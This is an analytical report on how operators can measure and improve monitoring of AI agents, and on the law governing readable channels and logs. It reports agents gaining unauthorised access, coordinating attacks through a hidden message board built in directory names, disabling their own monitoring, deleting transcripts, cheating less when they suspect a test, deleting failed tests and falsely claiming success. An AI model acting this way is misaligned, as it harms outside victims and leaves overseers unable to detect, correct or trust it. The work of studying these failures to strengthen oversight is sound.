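Seeded tests measure how well a monitor catches planted events, but not how many real ones there are. Two independent monitors can provide an estimate. Suppose one catches 40 real events in a year, the other catches 30, and 12 events appear on both lists. The first monitor caught 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all events, then its 40 catches imply a total of 100:

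estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the monitors found 58 different events, so about 42 escaped both. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 events that both monitors found. Even if the monitors are independent, a 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

Two monitors are rarely independent, since some events are easier for any monitor to catch. Suppose that half of 100 events are easy to catch and half are hard. The first monitor catches 70% of the easy events and 10% of the hard ones, and the second catches 50% and 10%. They still catch 40 and 30 events, but now they should have about 18 in common. The formula then gives a total of 67, a third below the true number. Using two copies of the same AI model as monitors would probably lead to a similar underestimate, because they are likely to miss the same events.

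The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor specialises in payments and the other in emails, they will have few catches in common even when both work well. An overlap of six instead of 12 would double the estimate to 200. False alarms would inflate it too, so someone must confirm the events on both lists. The method also cannot reveal kinds of harm that neither monitor can detect.

Anthropic has made two overlapping searches of its own records. In July 2026 it disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic came across the set, which contained a fourth incident,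 in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The formula would give a total of four, but that is weak evidence that there were no more. A search that missed half of all such incidents would have a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four again. The result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 53%, by the usual 95% standard. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the wider search, so the two searches were not independent. The very large number of transcripts is more reassuring, because the first search failed when its coverage was incomplete.

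### Rare harms and false alarms

Harmful events are usually rare, so most alerts from even an accurate monitor are false. Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions a month, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand (a false-alarm rate of 0.1%). It raises about 1,000 false alarms and nine true ones, so less than 1% of its alerts are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 84 hours.

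The operator could set the monitor to flag only one harmless action in 100,000. If it then caught four harmful events instead of nine, there would be about 14 alerts, and 29% of them would be real. The alerts would look far more trustworthy, but the detection rate would fall from 90% to 40%.

Most tests contain a much higher share of harmful events than ordinary traffic does. In a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless actions, the original monitor would raise about 450 true alarms and at most a few false ones. An operator should take the detection and false-alarm rates from a test, but calculate the share of real alerts for its own traffic. The detector that caught 36 of 38 planted answers also flagged 2 of 45 runs in which the agent had properly earned the answer. At that rate, a million honest runs would produce about 44,000 false alarms. Ordinary runs might cause fewer, because the researchers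 had made those 45 resemble cheating. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of one kind of cheating, and gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches.

Operators can reduce the work by checking in stages. In Anthropic's wider search, a simple first scan picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. But a second stage can't recover what the first misses. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful events that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

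Even then there may be too many alerts for people to read. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). According to ai-monitor's account of the AISI letter, automated monitoring on Anthropic's internal platform flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people looked at about 50. If those 50 were a random sample and none showed real harm, up to 6% of the flagged transcripts, or about 6,000, could still be harmful under the 3/*n* rule. If staff chose the 50 that looked worst, the result would be weaker evidence about the rest.

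Reading a random sample of the traffic that raised no alert is a fair check in principle, but it works poorly for rare events. If ten actions in a million are harmful, a person who reads 10,000 at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Seeded tests avoid this problem because the operator decides how many harmful events to plant.

### When a model recognises the test

A seeded test is informative only if the agent behaves as it would outside the test. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and this is probably the most serious limit on everything above. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports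 this figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them.

In the worst case, a test that the agent recognises provides no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. If an agent recognised 96% of 300 seeded tests, only 12 would count. A perfect score on those 12 would put the miss rate below about 22%, compared with about 1% if all 300 counted.

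That is too pessimistic if the agent notices a test but acts as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic measure, on which awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If 43% of the 300 tests were worthless, 171 would remain, and the limit would be just under 2%. The effect of test recognition on the model's behaviour therefore matters much more than its frequency, and cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about that effect.

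One way to measure the effect is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's instructions stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. But an operator who relied on an obvious test of Fable 5.2 would have underestimated the cheating in that task by a factor of about five.

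An agent's ability to recognise a test causes the most trouble when the test depends on the agent choosing whether to misbehave. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI report, found that experts disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. An operator who only wants to test the monitor can instead replay a recording of a real harmful event, in which the agent's behaviour is already fixed. But recordings contain only past misbehaviour, and a newer model may misbehave in other ways. A monitor that is itself an AI model might also recognise a planted event, and then do better on the test than in ordinary use.

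### Late discoveries

An operator should also measure how long detection takes. A monitor might catch 90% of data thefts within a year but only 30% within an hour, and the operator needs an early warning to have a chance of stopping the upload. In a seeded test, the operator should measure the time until a person learns of the event, because an unread alert prevents nothing unless the system also blocks the action.

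Several incidents in 2026 came to light slowly. The fourth case in Anthropic's records happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

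When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It has since begun monitoring tests while they run and tightened controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

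Sometimes the victim of an attack notices it before the AI's developer does. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. According to ai-monitor's account of the AISI letter, about 1,200 agents had been coordinating for five days, about 700 took part in the attack, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

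OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune. If it detects half of all such cases and publishes every one it detects, about 38 occurred. If it detects one in twenty, about 380 did. A rise in the published number could mean that agents were behaving worse or that monitoring had improved.

Reports from outsiders can help distinguish these possibilities, because they work like a second monitor. Suppose customers and other companies report 20 real incidents in a year, and the operator's monitor had already flagged 12 of them. That suggests a detection rate of about 60% for harms that outsiders notice. The estimate doesn't cover harms that outsiders can't see, such as an agent tampering with its operator's internal records.

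## What the law lets or requires operators to see

The law affects whether an operator can log everything its agents write, and whether it can offer customers a chat that nobody else can read. No major jurisdiction appears to have written rules specifically for AI channels that the operator can't read, so most of the relevant law concerns phones, messaging apps and cloud storage. Britain has reportedly ordered Apple to keep its customers' data readable, whereas EU privacy law generally forbids messaging companies from scanning messages without an exemption.

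### The secret order to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to change its products to make surveillance possible. The change may include weakening or removing encryption. Liberty's *Why we’re challenging the UK Government’s attempts to break encryption* explains that the company is not allowed to tell anyone it has received a notice.

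In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received a UK government order concerning Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting gives customers end-to-end encryption for much of what they store in iCloud, so that even Apple can't read it. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple soon withdrew the setting in the UK and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about state surveillance.

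British customers who had already turned the setting on still have it. Alexander Cohen, commenting on Schneier's *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026), explains that only a customer's own devices can change the setting, so Apple's servers can't turn it off. Two people in Britain with the same phone can therefore have different protection.

The order also angered the US government. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the British government had withdrawn the first notice but issued a second, which applied only to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple began another in July 2026.

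The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed, arguing that doing so would damage national security. The tribunal rejected this argument on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Secretary had produced no assessment showing that earlier disclosures about the case had done harm.

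The public still knows the order's content mainly through the press. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) summarises reports that Apple must remain able to decrypt its users' data so that intelligence agencies can receive it. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hold the main hearing in the first half of 2027.

A technical capability notice ensures that a company can comply with a warrant or similar authorisation. Agencies still need that authorisation to obtain anyone's data. The act covers a wide range of companies, including those that help people create or store communications, so it may extend to AI chat services. No published ruling appears to have tested this.

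### Lawsuits instead of orders

The US Congress is considering a less direct form of pressure, the STOP CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act, which would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services and app stores. In July, Senator Josh Hawley announced that he had got it added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as Mullin reports. The House version doesn't include this right to sue, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), and by 5 December negotiators had not published a final text. Congress will probably vote in the week of 7 December.

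Under the text the sponsor released in June, victims could sue a company that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosted abuse images or helped someone commit an exploitation offence. Recklessness usually means being aware of a substantial risk and disregarding it, which is easier to prove than knowledge. The Chinese edition of the same article, *美國國防授權法案協商中的 STOP CSAM Act 與端對端加密* (2026), adds that a victim could claim either actual losses or $300,000, plus legal fees, and that the court could award punitive damages. Victims could sue however long ago the offence took place.

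Under the bill, a court couldn't hold a company liable solely because it used end-to-end encryption, lacked the keys or declined to weaken its system. But the court could consider those facts as evidence of the company's motive or intent. Before Meta encrypted Messenger, for instance, its employees predicted that millions of abuse reports would disappear. A victim might use a forecast like that to argue that a company knew the risk and encrypted anyway.

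A company accused of knowingly or recklessly hosting images could also defend itself by proving that it couldn't remove them without compromising its encryption. EFF objects that a company can use this defence only after someone has sued. Small services may give up encryption to avoid the expense and bad publicity of a lawsuit. More than 100 groups that fight child exploitation and trafficking have asked congressional leaders to keep the bill in the defence legislation, arguing that lawsuits would bring victims justice and make complicit companies change.

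Both sides expect the threat of lawsuits to change how companies behave. If they are right, the protection for encryption may matter less in practice than it appears to, because a company that redesigns its product to avoid being sued never invokes that protection.

### What the EU permits and what it plans

Until April 2028, the EU's interim rules let companies scan messages for child abuse material if the messages aren't end-to-end encrypted. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) calls for companies that do this to use the least intrusive technology available, publish their error rates and delete the data within 12 months of detecting suspected abuse. It also warns that permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of everyone's messages interferes with the right to confidential communication.

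Negotiations on a permanent law are continuing, with the next round due on 8 December. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages, but *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded them. The dispute is now about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament would allow searches only for known images, among specific users and with prior approval.

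The interim scanning rules concern services that carry messages between people. The recitals of the European Electronic Communications Code, which defines these services, exclude exchanges of information between machines. The rules therefore probably neither permit nor forbid an operator to read messages between two agents, although data protection law would still apply if the messages contained personal data.

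The European Commission has a separate project on police access. It has promised a "Technology Roadmap on encryption" to identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The roadmap was due by mid-2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* found no indication that the Commission would propose a law to break encryption. The Commission also plans to support research that would give Europol new decryption capabilities from 2030, according to Wahl (2025).

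Many security specialists doubt that the roadmap can achieve both its aims. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, repeats a colleague's joke that the Commission is planning "a square that is also round".

The EU's e-evidence rules, which took effect on 18 August 2026, let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence. But the EU Innovation Hub's *First Report on Encryption* notes that the rules do not require providers to supply the data in readable form. An authority could therefore receive a complete copy of a conversation that neither it nor the provider can decrypt.

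### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help keep critical infrastructure safe. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

The act divides the duty to keep logs between the "provider", which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. These roughly correspond to the developer and the operator. Under Articles 19 and 26, each must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

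These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The manufacturer's payment agent probably isn't high-risk, so these articles wouldn't require a log of its work. An agent that rejected job applicants would need one. The log must record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the act doesn't generally require it to contain the text of every message. An entry might show that the agent rejected an applicant at 3 p.m. without including what it had written to a recruitment agency's agent.

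No article of the AI Act deals specifically with messages between agents of different firms. The manufacturer must keep the logs it controls, but it has no duty to obtain the agency's logs. If each firm recorded only its own agent's decisions, both could comply with the act without anyone keeping the conversation that led to those decisions.

Finance has stricter rules. Under the EU directive MiFID II, investment firms must record electronic communications about certain trades and client orders and keep them for at least five years. They must also take reasonable steps to stop staff from discussing these deals on private devices that the firm can't record. If two banks' AI agents negotiated such a trade, the duty to record the messages would probably apply even though no person had written them. The directive requires firms to be able to read their own channels without requiring them to give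 up encryption.

### "No knowledge, no liability"

A company that can't read its customers' AI chats may be harder to sue. Many claims against AI companies depend on what the company knew, or should have known, about the harm its chatbot could cause. Christakis and Swire cite as examples lawsuits over the suicides of minors and lawsuits against OpenAI over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

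This gives companies a bad incentive, because the more carefully they monitor conversations for signs of danger, the more evidence they collect that a plaintiff can later use to show they knew of the danger. A company whose chats run in a trusted execution environment, as Incognito Chat's do, has no such records. Christakis and Swire call this "no knowledge, no liability".

Their own analysis shows that the phrase is too strong, because plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have known enough to reduce the harm. A court would then have to examine decisions made before the conversation, such as how the company trained the model to refuse requests and what its safety checks looked for. Christakis and Swire conclude that accountability would have to move to this design stage. The plaintiff would still have to prove what the chatbot had said, which could be difficult if the user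 hadn't kept a copy.

The STOP CSAM Act would make it riskier for a company to claim ignorance in child abuse cases, because a court could treat its decision not to hold the encryption keys as evidence against it. If the company had written internally that it wanted to encrypt its chats to avoid knowing about abuse, the encryption might hurt its case more than help it.

Christakis and Swire also expect companies to refer fewer users to the police, because they would less often know enough to do so. As with the fall in abuse reports after Messenger was encrypted, a drop in referrals wouldn't show that fewer people were misusing the service.

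### Should someone have to be able to read AI channels?

Christakis and Swire consider whether sealed AI chats raise a new problem or only extend the "going dark" debate. One reason to call the problem new is that the company runs one end of the conversation. Police who ask WhatsApp for messages between two customers want a carrier to expose what other people wrote, whereas in a chat with Meta's AI, Meta's own product generates half of the text. Meta's model could give thousands of people dangerous advice that no one at Meta could read.

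But many of the choices are the same. A company chooses to encrypt, users choose the service, and readable alternatives remain available. Either way, lawmakers must decide whether the benefit to investigators justifies reducing the privacy and security of everyone else, most of whom are of no interest to the police.

Meta's ownership of the AI is a better argument for safety checks than for police access. Meta could test its model before release, run checks inside the protected environment and study conversations that users choose to share, all without keeping everyone's chats readable.

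The police have a different argument. Chatbot conversations became evidence in investigations of violent threats after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and in a case in Strasbourg in April 2026. OpenAI has referred some users to the police, though it controversially failed to do so before the shooting. A company can't make such referrals based on chats it can't read. TechRadar's *Europol doesn't only want an encryption backdoor, but also your metadata* quotes a related complaint from Europol about messaging, that end-to-end encryption makes warrants "unserviceable".

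The usual reply is that investigators have plenty of other data. Swire, Ahmad and Specter make this argument in a 2026 article on the third round of the "going dark" debate, the period since 2015, and Christakis and Swire extend it to chatbots. Swire co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent support. The argument is convincing when police already have a suspect whose phone and location they can investigate, but less so when someone has told only a chatbot about a planned attack, because police have no reason to look at that person's other data.

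CADE's *Technical community urges EU to ensure expert participation in encryption roadmap* describes an open letter in which 39 organisations and 43 experts argue that secure communication can't coexist with back doors for the police. A readability duty would also be easy to evade, since anyone can run an openly available AI model on their own computer.

Much of the disagreement depends on who would have to be able to read the channel and whether the government could then obtain the text. Existing and proposed laws treat these two questions separately.

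| Law | Must anyone be able to read the data? | Can authorities obtain it under this law? |
|---|---|---|
| UK notice to Apple, as reported | Yes, Apple | Only with a separate authorisation |
| STOP CSAM Act, as proposed | No, but being unable to may count as evidence | No, it lets victims sue |
| EU interim scanning rules | No, scanning is voluntary | No, companies choose what to look for and report |
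| EU e-evidence rules | No | Yes, though perhaps only in encrypted form |
| EU AI Act | Companies must keep event logs for high-risk systems | Regulators can request the logs |

An operator can usually keep its own logs without weakening encryption, because it controls one of the endpoints. A law requiring such logs would therefore avoid the main technical objection to back doors. Requiring Meta to make Incognito Chat readable would be a much larger change, since it would end the feature in its present form.

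Once an operator has a log, courts and police may be able to demand it under existing powers. OpenAI keeps its temporary chats for up to 30 days, and during that time a court can order it to produce them. Meta can't produce a conversation it never stored. A duty to keep logs for safety would therefore give the authorities more to ask for, even without new powers. Short retention periods and strict rules on who can open the logs would reduce this effect.

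The case for a duty to keep messages readable is strongest for an agent that acts for a company, such as one that pays suppliers. The company can record the messages itself, its agent's mistakes can harm outsiders, and the messages are usually about business. The case is weakest for a chatbot that someone asks about an illness. A personal agent that reads someone's medical emails and spends their money falls in between. For such an agent, lawmakers could require a record of purchases and other actions but not of the conversations that led to them.

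## Where the comparison between police and AI operators holds and where it fails

The law leaves most operators free to choose how much of their agents' traffic to read. An operator that wants to read less could cite the Dutch courts in support, with an argument like this:

1. Unreadable channels did not lower the success of prosecutions in court.
2. Success held up because other evidence made up for the missing content.
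3. AI operators have equivalent evidence.
4. Therefore, AI operators can rely on monitoring without reading the channel.

No published work appears to have made or tested this argument. The closest is by Christakis and Swire, who argue that sealing chatbot conversations closes off one source of evidence and leaves many others open. But they discuss police investigating a chatbot's users, not an operator monitoring its own agents.

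### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of the Dutch verdicts, within a few percentage points. But the argument needs the broader claim that encryption didn't reduce the share of crimes the police solved. Verdicts can't show this because they reveal only the convictions and, as Hartel and van Wegberg acknowledge, "the rest of the funnel remains opaque".

Some findings support the claim that other evidence made up for the missing messages. Police used none of their technical powers in about a fifth of the PGP cases, and Hartel and van Wegberg infer that police have more powers than they currently use. Swire, Ahmad and Specter conclude in their legal history, whose abstract Schneier reproduces, that the "golden age of surveillance" continues. However, the specialists whom Jansen and colleagues surveyed thought that teams succeed only about half the time when they can't open a potential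 piece of evidence.

Jansen and colleagues end their study with a comparison that helps with the third premise. Police have always known that a suspect's memory holds evidence they can't read, and they have always had to find ways around this. AI operators can sometimes look inside the model they are investigating. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its communication with other agents. An operator that can't read the communication may still be able to examine the other three, although it may need the developer's help with the internal computations and written reasoning.

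In that respect an operator's evidence is better than a detective's. But an agent may be able to tamper with the evidence about itself, whereas a suspect can't edit the phone company's tower records. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents disabled their own monitoring during routine tasks, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that agents in the Hugging Face attack found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. An operator's evidence is therefore equivalent to police evidence only if the agent can't tamper with it.

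Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A court needs enough evidence to convict someone of a past act, whereas an operator often needs evidence in time to stop an act in progress. The argument needs another premise, that the evidence would arrive in time, and experts disagree about whether it would. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts and found no consensus on whether watching a model's actions, combined with safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm.

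### How the two situations differ

| | Police and courts | AI operator | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A court judges past acts | Often needs to stop an act in progress | Harder |
| Position | Police stand outside the channel | May own an endpoint and can refuse to run what it can't log | Easier |
| Traces | Many crimes leave witnesses or physical traces | Some digital harms leave few | Harder |
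| Offenders | A convicted person is one offender | A model's fault can repeat across many copies | Harder to contain, easier to fix |
| Meaning of encryption | Most people use it by default, so it proves little | Can approve certain channels and treat any other as suspicious | Easier |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents illustrates the problem of timing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents in a service that OpenAI used to install software packages. The service gradually became a message board. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't grasp its significance. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to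 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

An investigator could use all these records to reconstruct the attack, but the records didn't prevent it. People at OpenAI could read the board, so encryption wasn't the obstacle. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the attack.

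(OpenAI says that an internal alert on 19 July led it to discover its agents' role, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In the AISI letter, as ai-monitor describes it, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.)

A digital harm can leave few traces, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The police department's notification email went to spam, and nobody at the department or Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Metadata would have been little help in detecting it, because the model's instructions ruled out actions such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). An operator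 who knew only that the agent had submitted a form would have seen nothing forbidden. The harm was in the text of the tip, which described a sighting the model had invented.

A small fault is more serious in an AI model than in a person because every copy of the model shares it. Suppose a fault causes harm in one task out of 10,000. A person with this fault who did 20 tasks a day would cause harm about once every 500 working days. A thousand copies of an agent, each doing 200 tasks a day, would cause harm about 20 times a day. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that a workforce of people who think independently has no equivalent to this shared fault. They add that the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter an agent.

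A correction to an AI model can reach every copy of it, whereas convicting one burglar doesn't reform the others. Copies also don't always behave alike. METR (2026), which investigated the Hugging Face attack with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 500 of the agents that had used the message board didn't join the attack. OpenAI reports that some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

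### Reasons to rely on monitoring

The best reason for an operator to rely on monitoring is that the operator decides whether an agent runs at all. The police can't make a suspect wait to buy a phone until they can tap it. Anthropic used a similar kind of control after the false tip, when it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

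Refusing to run an agent can have serious drawbacks, though. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the burden of effective oversight can undermine the main benefit of an agent, which is that it works on its own. OpenAI says its new safeguards have significantly delayed its research. An operator whose competitors are less careful may decide to run an agent it can't fully monitor.

Logging agents' actions, by contrast, takes few resources, as the short delays in the AgentLoupe tests suggest. But a log prevents nothing unless a person or program checks it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that agents produce actions faster than the people overseeing them "can meaningfully review". The operator therefore needs software to do most of the checking, and must make sure it covers every agent.

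Operators can also run repeated seeded tests to measure how much detection they lose without the text. No police force has had a comparable measurement for encryption. The main objection is that models increasingly recognise such tests, though operators can partly avoid this by replaying recordings of real misbehaviour.

### Reasons not to

Agents can act too quickly for people to intervene. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems. Another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. OpenAI later introduced a rule that staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, but an agent may need only six minutes to act.

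Software can react sooner than police can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of check runs at an endpoint, so encryption further along the channel doesn't affect it. But it can stop only the attempts it recognises, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

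Some harms can't be undone even if the operator notices them within seconds. *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether emergency shutdowns and rollbacks will work for agents that take irreversible actions. An operator can slow down just those actions. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring a person's approval for important transactions and a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. A cooling-off period can't recall leaked data, so a person has to approve any action that sends data out before the agent takes it.

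Scale is a weaker objection than it seems, because misbehaviour by hundreds of agents is hard to hide. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and on 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it failed. But noticing the failure was not enough. OpenAI's staff mistook it for a narrower security problem, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests without understanding that the agents had been coordinating.

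How much these objections matter depends on who controls the machines at each end of the channel and whether the operator can reverse the agents' actions.

### A company's own coding agents

Suppose a software company runs 50 coding agents on its own servers, and one agent divides a job into parts and sends instructions to the others. The company may not be able to read those instructions. Vaughan (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex stored such messages only in encrypted form by default. A programmer named Remizov has written a modified version that also keeps a readable copy of each message, up to 8 KiB, or roughly 8,000 characters.

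The company could still monitor these agents fairly well without that copy. Their work ends up in a code repository, which records every change and lets the company reverse it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Comparing the old and new code would reveal the missing test. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, and the company could check such claims against the review agent's record.

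Reading an agent's reasoning helps explain why it did something. Zhang found agents that wrote that they shouldn't disable tests, shortly before disabling them. A company that looked only at the repository would see a disabled test and might take it for an honest mistake. It could then correct the code without fixing the model.

The argument from the Dutch courts works best in this situation, because the company owns every endpoint, can keep its records where the agents can't edit them, and can undo most of the damage. It should still restrict the agents' access to passwords and the internet, since reverting a repository can't undo a leak. Owning the machines also doesn't help if the monitors are off, as they were when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

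### Two firms' agents on a private link

Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's AI sales agent over an end-to-end encrypted link. This is close to current practice. Reid and colleagues report that Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, although the suppliers' negotiators are still people.

Each firm can log the whole conversation at its own endpoint, but not the other agent's reasoning. The two agents may use a word such as "deadline" in different senses without either firm noticing the misunderstanding from its log before the goods arrive.

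In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit a few days later, during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. The company's log contains everything needed to explain the mistake, but the supplier already has a binding agreement, so the company can't simply reverse the deal as it could a change to its own code.

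Reid and colleagues propose that both agents confirm the terms in a standard format before they commit, and that each firm sign its part of a shared log that neither can secretly alter. A signature stops the firm from later denying that it made an entry, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true. Both measures require the supplier's agreement, which a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get.

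The private link causes a different problem when both firms benefit at other people's expense. If the agents of competing sellers agreed to keep prices high, both sellers would profit and their customers would pay more. Neither firm would have much reason to look for the agreement in its logs. A competition authority would have a reason, but it controls neither endpoint, so the authority rather than the operator is in the position of the Dutch police.

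Reading the messages might not be enough either, since pricing algorithms can learn to avoid competing without messaging each other. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted such algorithms. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. An authority would have to examine prices to detect this kind of harm.

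### Watching particular channels

Hartel and van Wegberg advise watching criminal service providers instead of weakening all encryption, partly for practical reasons. They argue that if the law restricted encryption, the authorities would have to check that every provider complied, and many legitimate users would move to tools that the police couldn't tap. Police could lawfully act against a company like Phantom Secure because they had good grounds to suspect that particular company.

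The direct AI equivalent would be a business that sells agents or private links mainly to criminals, which the police could investigate in much the same way. An operator could apply the same idea to its own system by leaving approved channels private and looking for channels its agents aren't permitted to use. OpenAI makes this distinction. It trains some agents to work together through a collaboration tool and doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. But it had meant to keep the agents in the Hugging Face attack apart, so any message between them was a warning sign, whatever its content. An operator can detect such a message without decrypting it.

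An AI operator writes the rules for its own agents and can forbid every channel it hasn't approved. The police can't rely on such a rule, because owning a cryptophone is legal.

Monitoring aimed at specialised channels can fail because people or agents may use ordinary ones instead. Published Dutch judgments involving WhatsApp outnumber those involving PGP phones by more than five to one, so police who watched only criminal phone companies would miss most of the cases in which offenders used encryption. OpenAI's agents built their message board inside a routine software service. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, the agents soon made a new board by writing messages in directory names. An operator that searched only for known messaging tools would have missed both boards. Operators would be safer blocking all traffic between agents except through a short list of monitored channels, as Reid and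 colleagues suggest, and checking any shared service in which agents can leave files or names for one another.

Agents can also do harm through a channel they are allowed to use, as the purchasing agent did when it exceeded its limit. An operator therefore needs to consider what each agent can do as well as how it communicates. It could require readable logs for any agent that can spend money, export customer records or reach the open internet, and allow a sealed channel for one that only summarises public documents.
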